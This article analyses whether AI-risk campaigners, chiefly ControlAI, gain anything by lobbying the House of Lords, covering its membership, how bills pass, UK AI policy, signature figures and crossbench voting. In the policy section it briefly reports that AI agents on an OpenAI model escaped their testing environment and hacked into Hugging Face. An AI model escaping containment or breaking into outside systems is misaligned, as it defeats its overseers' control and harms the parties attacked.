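# The House of Lords as a target for AI risk advocacy

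## The House of Lords and the case for lobbying it about AI

The House of Lords is the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Like the House of Commons, it examines bills and questions ministers, but its members, called peers, do not stand for election and have no constituencies. Most hold their seats for life. Peers can amend bills and delay most of them for about a year, but the Commons can then pass those bills without the Lords' agreement, and only the Commons can remove a government.

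Since late 2024, groups that warn of catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence have lobbied members of the House of Lords as well as MPs. Peers have responded by holding debates, questioning ministers, introducing their own bills and signing campaign statements. Whether lobbying peers is a sensible use of a campaigner's time depends on who the peers are and what they can do to a bill.

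### Who sits in the Lords

On 26 November 2026 the House had 796 sitting members, leaving out 19 on leave of absence or under suspension or disqualification.

| Group | Members | Share of the House |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 246 | 31% |
| Labour | 232 | 29% |
| Crossbench | 154 | 19% |
| Liberal Democrat | 79 | 10% |
| Non-affiliated | 45 | 6% |
| Bishops | 25 | 3% |
| Smaller parties, one independent and the Lord Speaker | 15 | 2% |

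No party has a majority. That would take 399 members, and Labour, the party of government, is 167 short.

Few votes draw close to the full House. On 16 April 2026 peers defeated the government by 225 to 144, according to the division record in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Conservatives cast 144 of the winning votes, which only equalled the losing side's total, so the defeat depended on the 81 peers who joined them from elsewhere in the House. The government lost more heavily eleven days later, by 316 to 165, according to UK Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). Both votes came before the last 85 hereditary peers lost their seats. The House of Lords Library counted 44 Conservatives among them, so their departure has shifted the numbers somewhat in the government's favour.

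Crossbenchers belong to an organised group that is not a party and issues no whip (an instruction to members on how to vote). Non-affiliated members belong to no group. The bishops are senior Church of England clergy who keep their seats only while they hold their dioceses. They sit as independent members and have a convenor but no leader or chief whip, according to Church in Parliament's *Lords Spiritual*. Crossbenchers, non-affiliated members and bishops together make up 224 of the 796 members, nearly as many as Labour has.

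Apart from the bishops, new members now join as life peers, whose heirs do not inherit their seats. The King creates the peerages on the prime minister's advice. Party leaders put forward names, the prime minister decides how many each party gets, and an advisory body, the House of Lords Appointments Commission, checks nominees' propriety and proposes some non-party members. The Prime Minister's Office's *Political Peerages July 2026* (2026) lists 26 people, of whom 16 were nominated by Labour, five by the Liberal Democrats and three by the Conservatives. The other two, a former appeal judge and a former head of the civil service, went to the crossbenches. Before these appointments, Labour had 216 members, 30 fewer than the Conservatives, according to UK Parliament's *Lords membership*. The gap is now 14.

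### How a government bill becomes law

A government bill is a proposed law that a minister introduces, with parliamentary time reserved for it. It can start in either House. If it starts in the Commons, the order is this:

1. Commons stages. MPs take the bill through first reading, second reading, committee, report and third reading.
2. First reading in the Lords. This is a formality, with no debate and no amendments.
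3. Second reading. Peers debate the purpose of the bill but do not change its text.
4. Committee stage. Peers go through the bill clause by clause and can amend it. Any peer may table an amendment, and the House can debate all of them, whereas in the Commons the chair selects.
5. Report stage. Peers can amend the bill again, and many of the important votes fall here.
6. Third reading. Peers can still make amendments, mostly to tidy the text or to hold ministers to an undertaking.
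7. Exchange between the Houses. MPs accept, reject or replace what the Lords did, and the bill goes back and forth until both Houses agree on the text. Everyone at Westminster calls this ping-pong. Peers can insist on their amendments, offer new ones or give way.
8. Royal Assent, which makes the bill an Act.

Peers can therefore alter the text at stages 4 to 7. Both April defeats came at stage 7, when peers voted to insist on amendments that the Commons had rejected. Those on the schools bill were numbered 38V to 38X, which suggests how much text the two Houses had already sent back and forth.

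All of this depends on the government introducing a bill to which peers can add provisions on AI, and the bill that campaigners most want has not appeared.

### What the campaigners want

The fear centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities across all or nearly all domains. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, sets out the argument that if such a system did not share human values, it might threaten humanity's existence, and people might be unable to control it. Rough adds that experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. The campaign group ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement that recalls warnings from scientists and company chiefs about extinction, and calls on the UK to deliver its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. The group counts more than 100 supporters, including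 some from the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It has also presented Downing Street with a full draft bill and is looking for a parliamentarian to introduce it. Other demands go further. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, and some campaigners want an international moratorium on developing it. A peer who signed the ControlAI statement endorsed binding rules and a warning about superintelligence, but did not endorse a ban by signing it.

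### Government policy from July 2024 to December 2026

Campaigners invoke Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised to introduce “binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models”. The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which set out its plans for the session. As Rough records, no such law had followed by October 2026. The government gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly to address illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

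Ministers gradually lowered expectations of an AI bill. In November 2025 one told peers that he could not confirm the timing of any such bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Two weeks later the technology secretary told lawmakers that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session either, as Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*. As she expected, no bill on the most powerful models followed the King's Speech of May 2026. When peers asked about AI legislation that July, the minister pointed them to a regulation for growth bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

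The government wants existing regulators to deal with AI at the point of use instead of passing a general law, so the medicines regulator would handle AI in medical devices and the financial regulator would handle AI in lending. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister defending this “context-based approach” in January 2026, and Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records Lord Leong promising legislation “where necessary” twelve days later. The approach is reasonable enough for many uses of AI, but it fits badly with the danger campaigners have in mind. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company. Because no customer was using the model, sector regulators had no use to supervise.

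Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 (LabourList, *Round up of Burnham's ministerial appointments*, 2026). His government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led on AI, and responsibility for AI passed to Kanishka Narayan, a Cabinet Office minister. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes an urgent question that put the new government under pressure over the department's closure.

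His early statements were mixed. In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September that the government was keeping “the full range of potential interventions under consideration”. At the Labour conference that month, he argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He added that he would not “do a bill for the sake of doing a bill”. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, called the claim about a ban “somewhat surprising”. The claim also does not address concerns about a system built in the United States or China, which British copyright law would not stop.

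The October policy was more concrete. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement that the government also made in the Lords, Narayan (2026) announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He reported that ministers had been working with the labs and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's access to new models before release. The institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models by voluntary agreement with their developers, so ministers had to negotiate its access. He also said ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI “loss of control risks”, for instance through the reporting of near misses. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and was then going through the Lords. Ministers would discuss proposals with parliamentarians, which gave peers an opening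 to address AI in a government bill already before them.

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that humans must remain in control of AI. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned that “AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them”, though the institute said it was highly uncertain. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), set out four guardrails for an international “Manchester Compact”: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The government's promised amendment to the cyber bill was a much smaller step, a commitment to review whether the bill's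 rules should cover government services.

A domestic AI bill remains some way off. Burnham wants common international principles first and has set no timetable for legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing of advanced models because Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it made rules alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Within a week, the government had asked other countries to agree to independent checks on developers and declined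 to require them at home. These positions are consistent if only joint action will work, but they leave campaigners without the law that Labour promised in 2024. Judging by the prime minister's first four months in office, Barker (2026) thought in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that his timeline “could shift dramatically”.

### The argument for lobbying peers

The case for spending effort on the Lords, given all this, comes down to five premises.

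1. Peers are reachable. Advocates can get a hearing from them even though peers have no constituents to write to them.
2. Peers are free to act. With no election to fight, and in many cases no whip to obey, they can take up a cause that their party has not adopted.
3. Peers are knowledgeable. Enough of them have relevant experience in science, regulation or security for their words to carry weight.
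4. Peers are equipped to raise the matter. The House gives them ways to put AI risk on the record and oblige a minister to answer.
5. Peers can change legislation. What they do can alter the text of government bills, or what ministers promise in order to get those bills through.

The fourth is the easiest to support. In October 2026 Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the House might pilot a regular question session on AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that there were no such plans, because members could already scrutinise fast-moving issues through topical oral questions, urgent "private notice" questions and written questions. The third needs more care than it usually gets, since distinguished peers do not necessarily know about AI. None of the biographical notes for the 26 peers nominated in July 2026 mentions it.

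The case depends mostly on the fifth, because the other four could all be true of a chamber that debated well but had no effect on legislation. Peers may be able to change bills in general and still achieve little on AI if the government never brings forward a suitable one. The cyber bill is the closest available, and Burnham conceded, according to Business Quarter, that it does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

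Lobbying the Lords can succeed in three ways, and people often offer evidence of one as evidence of another. Access means that a peer takes the meeting or reads the briefing. Attention means that the subject is raised publicly, in a speech, a question, a signature or a minister's reply. Leverage means making a government do something it would not otherwise have done. ControlAI's list of supporters is good evidence of access and some evidence of attention. The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers won attention, but according to Stan's report the government refused, replying that a ban was not the right approach. Even when the Lords defeats the government on an amendment, the result is only potential leverage until ministers concede something, because MPs can reject the amendment.

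It is hard to show that the Lords influenced policy, even when it moves the campaigners' way. Burnham's speech about human control was much like what campaigners had been asking ministers to acknowledge. But in the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister attributed his intervention to AISI, to other leaders and to conversations with the leading labs. He also spoke just after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Two years of pressure from parliamentarians may have contributed. Crediting peers with a share of the result would require more specific evidence, such as a clause or ministerial undertaking that the government had resisted until the Lords pressed for it.

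## How advocates reach members who have no constituents

An MP's office will usually ask anyone who writes in about AI for a postcode. By convention MPs deal only with their own constituents, so staff sort letters by address before considering what they say. An MP answers to tens of thousands of voters, some of whom need help with a visa or a benefit claim, and any of whom can vote for someone else at the next election. A campaign that wants every MP to hear from a constituent needs supporters in all 650 constituencies.

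Anyone can write to any peer, and to as many peers as they like, but peers do not have to reply. They have no constituency casework and cannot be voted out, so they can easily ignore a letter, and often they have no one to handle their post. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reported that a typical MP has three to five staff, while some peers have no dedicated staff.

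ControlAI has tried to reach peers on a large scale and has published a good deal about the results. García Martínez leads its work with UK parliamentarians. Nearly all the available figures come from the group itself or from people close to it.

### ControlAI's method

The campaign tries to move each parliamentarian through five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament.

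García Martínez started with parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, found this slow, and switched to contacting people cold. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group contacted every lawmaker in the UK. Most of the advice on making contact is about persistence. Parliamentarians get a lot of mail, so a third or fourth message may arrive at a better moment, and García Martínez reports that nobody was angry about the reminders. At the end of a meeting, staff ask which colleagues might also be interested. If one of those colleagues is hard to reach, staff ask for an introduction.

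A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and usually two of the group's staff attend. Of the first 70 or so parliamentarians briefed, 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for tasks such as help with a speech. Staff introduce the risk of human extinction from AI by showing the parliamentarian a 2023 statement that calls reducing that risk a global priority, and letting them read the signatures. These include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If staff opened by making the claim themselves, the listener would reasonably wonder how a campaigner could know.

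Staff then point out that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and cannot fully explain how the finished systems work. They argue that the makers of powerful AI should have to show that it is safe, just as engineers must show that a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. Staff also bring press cuttings and a poll that the group ran with YouGov, in which 79% of people supported creating a UK AI regulator. The poll presumably counts for less with a peer who will never stand for election.

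Some parliamentarians suspect that technology bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investment. Advocates answer that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions so they could speak out too. One staffer called ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes", and one parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

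Staff then ask for a signature. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on superintelligence has three short paragraphs. It warns of extinction, credits specialised AI with helping growth, innovation and public services, asserts that superintelligent systems “would compromise national and global security”, and calls for binding regulation. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word “extinction”. More than 100 parliamentarians did, and the drafting may help to explain why. Signatories repeat a warning that other people gave and ask the government to keep its own promise, so only the sentence about security commits them to a contentious view of their own. Staff made the case for prohibiting superintelligence later, once parliamentarians understood the issue, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers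 on the Threat from AI*.

The fourth step is for supporters to speak in their own words. For example, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the ControlAI statement and suggests the AI Security Institute as the regulator. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, has become one of the campaign's public faces. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes her as leading the effort through ControlAI.

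The last step is to use Parliament's own procedures, and ControlAI has had some success with this. Peers debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI acknowledges its part in the amendment in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The group also drew up the superintelligence bill that Sobel introduced in the Commons, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

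The September 2026 letter in support of that bill shows how a first signature can lead to a larger commitment. Stan reported that 15 former ministers signed it. The signatories included Lord Butler (a former head of the civil service), Lord Goldsmith (a former Conservative minister) and Baroness Foster (a former first minister of Northern Ireland), all of whom had already signed the milder statement. Baroness Benjamin, the broadcaster, also signed the letter, although she was not on ControlAI's published list of the statement's supporters in May.

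### Are peers easier to win over than MPs?

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings, 42% of them to MPs, 35% to peers and 22% to members of the devolved legislatures. These percentages include 14 meetings that only staff attended. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of those, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses.

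ControlAI's published list from about that time has slightly fewer names: 44 MPs (one of whom appears twice), 44 peers and 32 devolved members. The table uses the names on this list and the size of the Lords in November 2026. The House was larger while the campaign was recruiting, so the true percentages for peers would be a little lower.

| | MPs | Peers | Devolved members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 650 | 796 | 279 |
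| First briefings (approximate) | 59 | 49 | 31 |
| Briefings as a share of members | 9.1% | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| Names on the statement | 44 | 44 | 32 |
| Names as a share of members | 6.8% | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Names per briefing | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

ControlAI briefed about one in 11 MPs and one in 16 peers, and it also signed up a larger share of MPs than of peers. If the group did approach everyone, peers were slightly less likely than MPs to agree to a meeting, though staff may not have pursued both Houses equally hard.

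The bottom row shows nine signatures for every ten briefings for peers, against seven or eight for MPs. These ratios can't be read as success rates, because the figure for devolved members is above one. That is only possible if some people signed without a briefing (or signed after February, when the count of briefings stops).

Many signatories must have signed without being won over at a meeting. ControlAI's conversion rate of about 48.5% covers only people who came to a meeting without already supporting the campaign. Applied to all 140 first briefings, that rate gives 68 signatures, and applied to the more than 160 meetings also mentioned in the assessment, it gives about 78. Roughly 50 of the 125 signatories therefore signed by email, supported the campaign before their meeting began, or came in by some other route.

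Those signatures could explain the whole difference between the Houses. If briefings persuaded MPs and peers equally often, at 48.5%, they would have produced about 29 of the MPs' signatures and 24 of the peers'. The other 15 MPs and 20 peers would have signed without a persuasive meeting. The published figures are consistent with this, but also with briefings succeeding more often with peers than with MPs, or less often. Only separate conversion rates for each House would show which is correct.

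Some of the other routes depend on constituents, so they should work better with MPs than with peers. By the assessment's estimate, emails from the public led directly to between five and ten signatures. García Martínez says constituents' messages made the subject more prominent for MPs, who then saw trusted colleagues getting involved. Introductions from existing supporters can work in either House, and a peer who has sat beside the same people for 15 years may be well placed to make them. The number of signatures that came from introductions is unknown.

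The conversion rate also rose over time. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers the group had met went on to sign. The average over 140 briefings was 48.5%, so nearly two in three of the later briefings would have had to succeed, unless some lawmakers from the early briefings signed later. García Martínez attributes the rise to colleagues making introductions once the group had 40 or 50 supporters, after which each new signature took less work.

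The totals show little sign of that momentum lasting. The campaign took about a year to pass 100 supporters, in December 2025, and then slowed, adding about 25 in the next five months. Ahmed gave the total as more than 125 in July 2026, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave “over 125” in August. Round numbers can hide some growth, and the group may have been putting its effort into a ban, which it was by then asking its supporters to back. Still, the easiest people to reach may already have signed.

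Eight of the 44 peers on the campaign's list held their seats as hereditary peers: Lords Bethell, Camrose, Colville, Fairfax, Howe, Inglewood, Ravensdale and Strathcarron. The reform of 2026 removed them unless they have returned with life peerages, so the campaign's support among sitting peers could be as low as 36. Losing them would be a setback for a group that had invested in people who seemed to have seats for life. Camrose was an especially useful supporter because he is a former minister for AI.

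### Other groups that have reached peers

PauseAI UK, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, has also won support from peers. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments on safety. Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, signed the letter and also support ControlAI's statement, so adding up the supporters of different campaigns would count some people twice.

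Academics also reach peers, often to discuss other aspects of AI. In July 2026, Oxford researchers took part in Evidence Week, an event at Westminster where they discussed their work with parliamentarians, including the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. Their subject was Britain's dependence on AI systems from abroad, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). They didn't need to persuade Clement-Jones to take an interest in AI, because he already supported ControlAI.

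### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months with the results of eight other British campaigns, and concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient. They have an obvious conflict of interest, which they disclose. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. They also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

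Five of the eight are poor matches. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. The Conservative Environment Network asked MPs to join a caucus, and the development charity Results UK counts membership of cross-party groups, which commits a parliamentarian to very little. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of Conservative MPs who wrote letters to a newspaper. The other three are closer matches: the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership; Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill; and the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for what became the Climate Change Act 2008.

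The assessment credits ControlAI with 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each member of staff who works on lobbying. Those figures include the 32 members of devolved legislatures, but the other three campaigns' totals cover only Westminster. The comparison below is for Westminster alone and uses the assessment's estimates of staff numbers.

| Campaign | Westminster supporters | Supporters per year | Per lobbying staff member per year |
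|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 70 | 23 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 118 | 6–12 |

This is slightly unfair to ControlAI, because its three lobbyists spent part of their time on the devolved legislatures. Even so, by this measure ControlAI was slower than the People's Pledge and no more efficient than Zero Hour. A similar problem affects the claim that ControlAI has signed up 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. The calculation appears to divide all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. Counting only the 93 signatories at Westminster gives 6.6%.

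The result is still respectable for a small organisation with an unfamiliar cause. Britain had passed the Climate Change Act long before Zero Hour started, and polls showed 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge launched. The assessment also claims that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts, which is doubtful. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on deepfakes, an earlier cause, lists Lord Browne and Lord Fairfax as supporters, and both later signed the statement on superintelligence. The list is undated, but it includes Anna Firth, who lost her seat in the Commons in July 2024, so at least some of these relationships probably existed before the superintelligence campaign began.

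Zero Hour, which relies on pressure from constituents, won over 192 MPs and 54 peers, so peers make up 22% of its supporters in Parliament. ControlAI relies mostly on private briefings by its staff, and peers make up about half of its supporters at Westminster. This difference is what one would expect if constituents' letters move MPs but have little effect on peers, though two campaigns on different subjects are hardly proof. A group with a few good briefers and no mass membership may therefore find the Lords a relatively good use of its time, even if peers are no easier to persuade than MPs. Zero Hour has still won over more peers than ControlAI, but it has campaigned for four years longer.

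Signatures also measure an early stage of a campaign. The Big Ask got a law passed, and the People's Pledge arguably played some part in bringing about a referendum. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that many campaigns win support in Parliament but stall before changing the law, and that some of the parliamentarians might have reached the same views without a briefing.

### Companies talk to ministers

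While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, AI companies and their allies were meeting ministers. Using official disclosures for the 15 months from October 2024, the assessment counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or pro-AI organisations. ControlAI had about one. At the technology department alone, industry had 314 meetings, around five a week, and outnumbered other voices by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 of the industry meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. The figure of 28 does not quite fit the 8.7 to 1 ratio, but the imbalance is very large on either figure.

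Ministers would be negligent if they never spoke to the industry they are responsible for, so a meeting does not prove undue influence. The figures are also not directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. It has briefed the Prime Minister's office, which most small campaigns do not manage to do.

Peers may be reachable partly because companies can meet more powerful people. Someone who can see the technology secretary has less need to spend 45 minutes with a backbench peer. García Martínez found that several parliamentarians, especially MPs and their staff, were used to hearing from technology firms about the benefits of AI and welcomed a briefing about the risks. If companies do pay less attention to the Lords, campaigners face less competition there, but that would be because peers have less power. Nobody can check how often companies meet peers, because neither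 House publishes its members' meetings as departments do for ministers.

### Payment, disclosure and help with speeches

The law does little to restrict anyone who wants to lobby a peer. The UK's statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. It does not cover contact with backbench peers or lobbying by in-house staff, whether they work for Google or ControlAI.

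The restrictions apply to the peers themselves. Most receive a daily allowance instead of a salary and may have outside jobs. The House of Lords Code of Conduct requires them to register their relevant interests publicly, including directorships, paid work and significant shareholdings, and to declare an interest when they speak on a related subject. The Code also bans paid advocacy. A peer may not take money to influence Parliament or ministers on someone's behalf, or use parliamentary proceedings to seek a benefit exclusively for an organisation that pays them. Independent commissioners investigate complaints.

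These rules permit a good deal. A peer with a paid post at an AI company could not ask for a favour for that company alone, but could declare the post and then argue that regulation would damage the whole industry. The openness of the Lords can therefore help companies as well as campaigners, and a company can offer a peer a directorship, while ControlAI can offer a briefing and some press cuttings.

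Critics can also point out that the campaign has helped peers with their work in the chamber. ControlAI describes its work at Westminster as advising on legislation, amendments and debates. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the January 2026 debate on an international moratorium, he thanked ControlAI for “the support it is giving me”, without specifying what the support was (Parallel Parliament, 2026). And although ControlAI is a non-profit, it has wealthy backers of its own, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*.

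The usual defence is that peers disclose these links. A company's payments to a peer appear in the register, and Hunt named ControlAI in his second sentence, so listeners could take both into account. That is a fair answer to a charge of secrecy. Outside groups brief parliamentarians on every subject, and peers without staff could hardly manage without that help. In the same debate, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara said his speech was entirely his own work and thanked a research centre at Glasgow University for recent discussions.

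Disclosure does less to address the complaint about unequal resources. Disclosing a peer's paid interest does not give the other side a peer to argue its case, and an unpaid briefing from a company need not appear in the register. Campaigners who want to rely on the Lords have to assume that companies can reach peers whenever they think it worth the effort.

Gaining access to peers does not let either side control what those peers later argue. Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Even Berger, speaking as the face of ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that success for her would include “serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities”,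 which the statement she signed does not mention.

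## Independence from party and length of service

Peers are free to speak their minds for several reasons. No peer faces re-election, crossbenchers have no party whip, and the parties' whips have few ways to punish peers who rebel. These freedoms affect voting in different ways, and crossbenchers, who have the most freedom, vote least often.

### How crossbenchers vote

The crossbenchers have a convenor, a small staff who circulate papers, and a weekly meeting, but the meeting never produces a common position. Meg Russell, then director of the Constitution Unit at University College London, explained this in evidence to Canadian senators whose government wanted to fill their chamber with independents. According to the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Special Committee on Senate Modernization* (2016), she had looked for factions, such as a left-wing set of crossbenchers who worked together,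 and found none. Doctors tended to know other doctors, and former civil servants knew each other, but even they did not organise, and the crossbenchers as a whole resisted attempts to organise them.

Nobody can therefore commit the crossbenchers to vote as a bloc, so a campaigner who persuades the convenor has gained only one peer's support. Ministers face the same difficulty, and Russell noted that they had got into the habit of speaking to the group themselves when they wanted support for a bill.

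Getting crossbenchers to vote at all is harder still. Russell put their turnout at 10–20%, and said that members often don't vote on subjects they don't know well. Between November 1999 and May 2005 the government whipped 806 divisions, in which an average of 18 crossbenchers voted, about a tenth of the group. More than 50 voted in only 19 of those divisions. Turnout was highest on constitutional questions, civil liberties, and sexual and family morality.

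Later figures are similar. In 2014–15, 45% of crossbenchers took part in ten or fewer votes, compared with 8% of party peers, according to Left Foot Forward's *New research shows non-partisan peers showed up to less than half* (2015). In 2016–17, 41% of crossbench and non-affiliated peers voted fewer than ten times, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The facts are clear*. The society, which also produced the 2014–15 figures, wants an elected upper house and so has a reason to publicise absence, but its numbers are consistent with Russell's. Crossbenchers may have innocent reasons for voting less, since many have demanding jobs elsewhere and nobody tells them when they are needed or summarises the bill for them.

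Crossbenchers who do vote tend to disagree with each other. The Rice index measures a group's unity as the gap between the percentages voting each way, so a group scores 100 if everyone votes together and zero if it splits evenly. From 1999 to 2005 the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both scored about 99, while the crossbenchers scored 50, equivalent to a three-to-one split. The crossbenchers cast 63% of their votes against the government, but votes from other crossbenchers cancelled out many of these.

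Removing every crossbench vote would have changed the result in 50 of the 806 divisions in 1999–2005. Crossbenchers were decisive in 47 of the government's 283 defeats, or one in six, and most of those 47 were close. After 2010 the coalition parties together had a majority among peers who took a whip, so a defeat depended on large numbers of crossbenchers voting against the government. They rarely did so in large enough numbers, according to *Parties and crossbenchers voting in the post 2010 House of Lords*.

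The table applies the same test to six votes from 2024 and 2025. In each pair of figures the votes in favour come first.

| Bill and date | Result | Crossbench votes | Result without crossbenchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets, 14 May 2024 | 228–213 | 31–6 | 197–207 |
| Victims and Prisoners, 21 May 2024 | 211–208 | 32–1 | 179–207 |
| Water, 20 November 2024 | 82–172 | 10–11 | 72–161 |
| Water, 20 November 2024 | 279–136 | 32–9 | 247–127 |
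| Bus Services, 2 April 2025 | 214–216 | 18–23 | 196–193 |
| Bus Services, 2 April 2025 | 242–157 | 13–11 | 229–146 |

The crossbenchers decided both of the May 2024 votes. According to Parallel Parliament, they were nearly unanimous on the victims bill, but on the water bill they split almost evenly on one question and by more than three to one on another the same day. Its records also show that they decided the closest of the bus votes, by a net five votes. Six divisions are too few to show how often crossbenchers decide votes, but the three they decided all had margins of 15 or less.

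Crossbenchers did not decide the government's defeat on 16 April 2026. UK Parliament lists 19 of them on the winning side, including Baroness Kidron, who supports ControlAI's statement. Without them, the opposition would still have had 206 votes to the government's 144 or fewer.

Crossbenchers can influence a bill without voting on it. Russell thought that ministers argued from evidence because they had to defend their policies to respected experts with no party, and that this effect spread to the party benches. That might well help a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence get a fair hearing. But an amendment on AI would normally need the support of at least one large party before crossbench votes could carry it.

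### Party peers and their whips

Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat peers make up 557 of the 796 sitting members, or 70%. The share was much the same in 2015, when the Electoral Reform Society's *Party over Principle* warned against mistaking the Lords for a non-partisan chamber.

Party whips have less power over peers than over MPs. An MP who loses the whip may have to fight the next election without the party's name, which usually means losing. A peer who loses the whip keeps the seat and sits as a non-affiliated member. The party can still withhold front-bench jobs and committee places, which matters to an ambitious peer but hardly at all to a 78-year-old former cabinet minister.

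Yet party peers almost always vote with their party. On Public Whip, a website that tracks votes in both Houses, the first five party peers listed alphabetically have rebellion rates between 0.4% and 1.7%. Five of the first six Labour MPs on the same list have rates below 2%, so these peers look no more rebellious than MPs, who have far more to lose. The two crossbenchers in the same part of the list as these peers vote differently from most of their group 23–25% of the time.

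Party peers seem to vote with their party more out of loyalty than fear. In a 2005 survey of peers, 83% of Labour members, 89% of Liberal Democrats and 58% of Conservatives agreed that party peers had a duty to vote with their party all or most of the time. Many peers have spent their working lives serving their party. The Electoral Reform Society found that a quarter of the political appointees between 1997 and 2015 were former MPs.

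Peers who disagree with their party are more likely to miss a vote than to rebel, and the whips encourage this, because an absence loses the party one vote whereas a rebellion also gives one to the other side. The Labour government was defeated 283 times from 1999 to 2005. It would have avoided only eight of those defeats if every Labour peer who voted had voted loyally, but 93 if at least two thirds of Labour peers had turned up each time. A Labour peer who worries about superintelligence may help campaigners most by staying away from the vote.

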